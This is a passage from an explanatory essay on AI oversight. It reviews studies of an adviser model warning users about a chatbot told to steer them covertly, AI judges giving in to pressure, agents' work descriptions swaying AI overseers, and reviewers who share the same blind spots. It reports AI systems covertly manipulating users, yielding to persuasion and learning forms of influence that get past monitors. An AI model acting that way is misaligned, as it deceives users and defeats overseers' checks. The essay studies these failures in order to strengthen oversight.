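Another AI system could act as the reviewer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 online participants, who each made four decisions after talking to a chatbot. The participants chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment fund, and decided how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to steer the participant toward a particular choice. In the other two, it helped without a hidden goal.

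Some participants also had an adviser, a second model that read the conversation. After each of the chatbot's messages, the adviser could privately warn the participant or stay silent. It could not block the chatbot's messages or see its private reasoning, and the participant made the final decision.

With the adviser, the steering succeeded in 30.4% of cases, down from 65.4% without it. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario, it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

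The adviser also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the chatbot had no hidden goal, participants with an adviser made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the adviser often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of the other mistakes were less serious. For example, participants who refused to give the coding assistant a whole folder usually offered to upload the files it needed.

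Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often chatbots try to steer people. Suppose a chatbot has a hidden goal in 10 of 1,000 conversations. At the rates in the experiment, the adviser would prevent about 3.5 successful attempts and cause about 85 worse decisions in the other 990 conversations. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the adviser does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations involve steering. It could be worth using at lower rates for important decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to a company's files.

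Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In the main comparison, the steering succeeded 34.7% of the time without an adviser, 10.8% with an adviser as capable as the chatbot, and 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user. The weaker adviser's result is encouraging because overseers may have to supervise systems more capable than any reviewer they trust. But the loss in honest conversations averaged 14.8 points, which was larger than in the human study, and single models predicted people's behavior poorly.

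The experiment does not show why the adviser worked. Participants may have learned something from its warnings, or just become more careful because it was there. In the simulations, telling the model that played the user to be skeptical worked nearly as well as some advisers.

Nobody had trained the chatbot to get past the adviser, either. A model trained on the approval of users who had advisers might learn forms of influence that the advisers miss, just as the booking chatbot learned other forms of influence when a filter stopped it from lying. Because the adviser cannot block messages, users remain free to decide, but those who already trust the chatbot can ignore every warning.

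### AI judges under pressure

Developers already use AI judges to compare answers and filter training data. Unlike Dennis, the tax rater whose standards shifted over six months, an AI judge will not gradually change as it reads thousands of confident answers, provided its developer keeps the same version and gives it no memory of earlier cases. However, the answer it is reviewing or what someone tells it during the review can still sway it.

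Wu tested whether human raters would notice a false record of their choices, and in the same paper tested fifteen AI models. Each model read 200 pairs of AI replies, chose the better reply in each and explained why. In one condition, the next message correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results in this condition, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined this pressure with a false statement about their choice.

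In another condition, the message calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had actually rejected. Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of trials. Most of the models could therefore identify their original choice, but they still abandoned it under pressure.

Some models seem to have relied on their written explanations to notice the false statement. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Six models still objected almost every time. A developer who wants an AI judge to stand by its decisions should therefore test it with and without a record of its reasons.

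Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when they had originally chosen the reply that human raters rejected. Wu treats these choices as weak preferences, which would mean that AI judges are easiest to sway in close cases. But a model can disagree with human raters and still strongly favor its own choice, so disagreement is only a rough sign of a weak preference.

Giving in to pressure was not always a mistake. The pairs often had no clearly correct answer, and the pressure came from the person who had asked for the judgment, whom the model may have been trying to please. A developer can stop a system under review from arguing with its judge after the verdict, but it is harder to keep persuasion out of the work being judged. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, the tone of a summary alone swayed a fixed copy of the model.

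### When a record of careful work backfires

AI agents often submit their work with a description of the steps they took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed description makes an AI overseer too trusting. Five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, such as the budget. The overseers also saw short customer reviews, one of which exposed the error if there was one.

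The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews the same but varied the description of the work, giving none, a short summary, or a detailed account of each check. The most elaborate description included a specific claim to have verified the requirement that the recommendation broke.

The descriptions did not make the overseers miss more errors. They rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the description. But when the customer reviews were not labeled by restaurant, the overseers also rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% with a detailed description compared with 39% with none. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, this rate rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate description. The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

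Many of the wrong rejections happened because the overseers could not tell which restaurant a review was about. With the most elaborate description, adding labels reduced Qwen's wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. But for three of the five models, more detailed descriptions still led to more wrong rejections. These models seem to have treated each claimed check as something they had to confirm, and rejected the recommendation if they couldn't.

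An overseer's mistakes may not show up in its confidence. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A company that sent only low-confidence decisions to a person would catch few of these mistakes.

Extra caution can be worthwhile if missed errors are very harmful. Across 500 correct and 500 wrong recommendations without labels, a detailed description prevented about 7 missed errors but caused about 105 additional wrong rejections. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate that a missed error would have to be about fifteen times as harmful as a wrong rejection to justify the description.

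The study shows that an AI system can affect its overseer's verdict without changing the quality of its work. Training a system on Qwen's approval would reward it for leaving out descriptions of its work, even if people needed them to understand what it had done. The study covered only 19 tasks, and the evidence of an error was always visible, so it does not show whether a detailed description could hide an error that is hard to find.

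### Why more reviewers may not help

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will miss 2.8%.

Now suppose 10% of the wrong answers are written in a style that all the reviewers find convincing. Each reviewer misses 82% of these and 2% of the others, so each still misses 10% of wrong answers overall. The table shows the share of wrong answers that would pass under different rules.

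| | One reviewer | Majority of three | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Shared weakness for one style | 10% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

With the shared weakness, a majority vote hardly improves on a single reviewer. Requiring all three reviewers to approve helps more, but it still lets through 55 times as many wrong answers as it would if their mistakes were independent. It would also reject more correct answers, since any one reviewer could block them.

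Training can make the problem worse by favoring whatever style gets past the reviewers. If convincing answers grew to half of all wrong answers, one reviewer would miss 42% of the wrong answers and a majority vote of three would miss 46%. The majority would do worse because most reviewers fall for the convincing style and would often outvote the one who noticed the error.

Human reviewers who use the same AI system for months can develop a shared weakness, and AI reviewers may have one from the start if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data. For example, the two Claude models in the study by Chen and colleagues responded to descriptions of the work in much the same way. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which models rated their own outputs higher because these were more familiar. A copy of a model is therefore a poor substitute for an outside reviewer of that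 model's work.

A developer can plant errors in the work under review and count how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 100 out of 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same ones. In the example with the shared weakness, both would miss about 68. Replacing one reviewer with a person who has not used the system, or with a model from another developer, may reduce the overlap. The reviewers should also record their verdicts before seeing each other's, or a person may copy the AI reviewer's mistakes.

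### Testers outside and inside the company

People who work for an AI company have a stake in its success, even if they try to be impartial. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update knew the model well enough to notice a problem, but OpenAI overruled them.

Outsiders could have a larger role, either by testing a finished model before its release or by working inside the company as evaluators while it trains the model.

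Outside testers can have less of a stake in a release than employees do, but this depends on who chooses and pays them. A tester who relies on the company for future contracts has a reason not to upset it. Section 57 avoids this conflict by having the regulator appoint the certifiers, and a law on AI testing could do the same.

Outside testers may also be less exposed to the model, especially if they have not used it before, but they may know little about how the company trained it. In the study by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed harmful behavior. To catch such behavior, outside testers would need access to the situations used in training and enough time to study them.

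Evaluators inside a company could learn much more, because they could follow a model through training and ask engineers about unexpected results. However, they would probably spend months reading its outputs, might use it in their own work, and could come to share their colleagues' hopes for the project. Moving them between companies would limit their attachment to one employer and their exposure to one model, but with each move they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

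Neither kind of evaluator can stop a project just by finding a problem. A law could let a regulator block a release based on the evaluators' findings, even if the company disagreed. It could also require a delay before each release to give evaluators time to test the model. A fixed delay would not ensure that the model's influence on staff who had already used it had faded.

The arrangement in section 57 suggests dividing the work. Evaluators inside the company could collect evidence, and a separate group who had not used the model could decide whether the project should continue. This group would still depend on what the evaluators chose to report. Unlike a nurse who describes a patient to an independent doctor but has not received the patient's stimulation, the evaluators may already have been influenced by the model they describe. The deciding group should therefore see original test results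 and some randomly chosen outputs, as well as the evaluators' conclusions. Reading those outputs would expose them to the model too, though far less than months of working with it.
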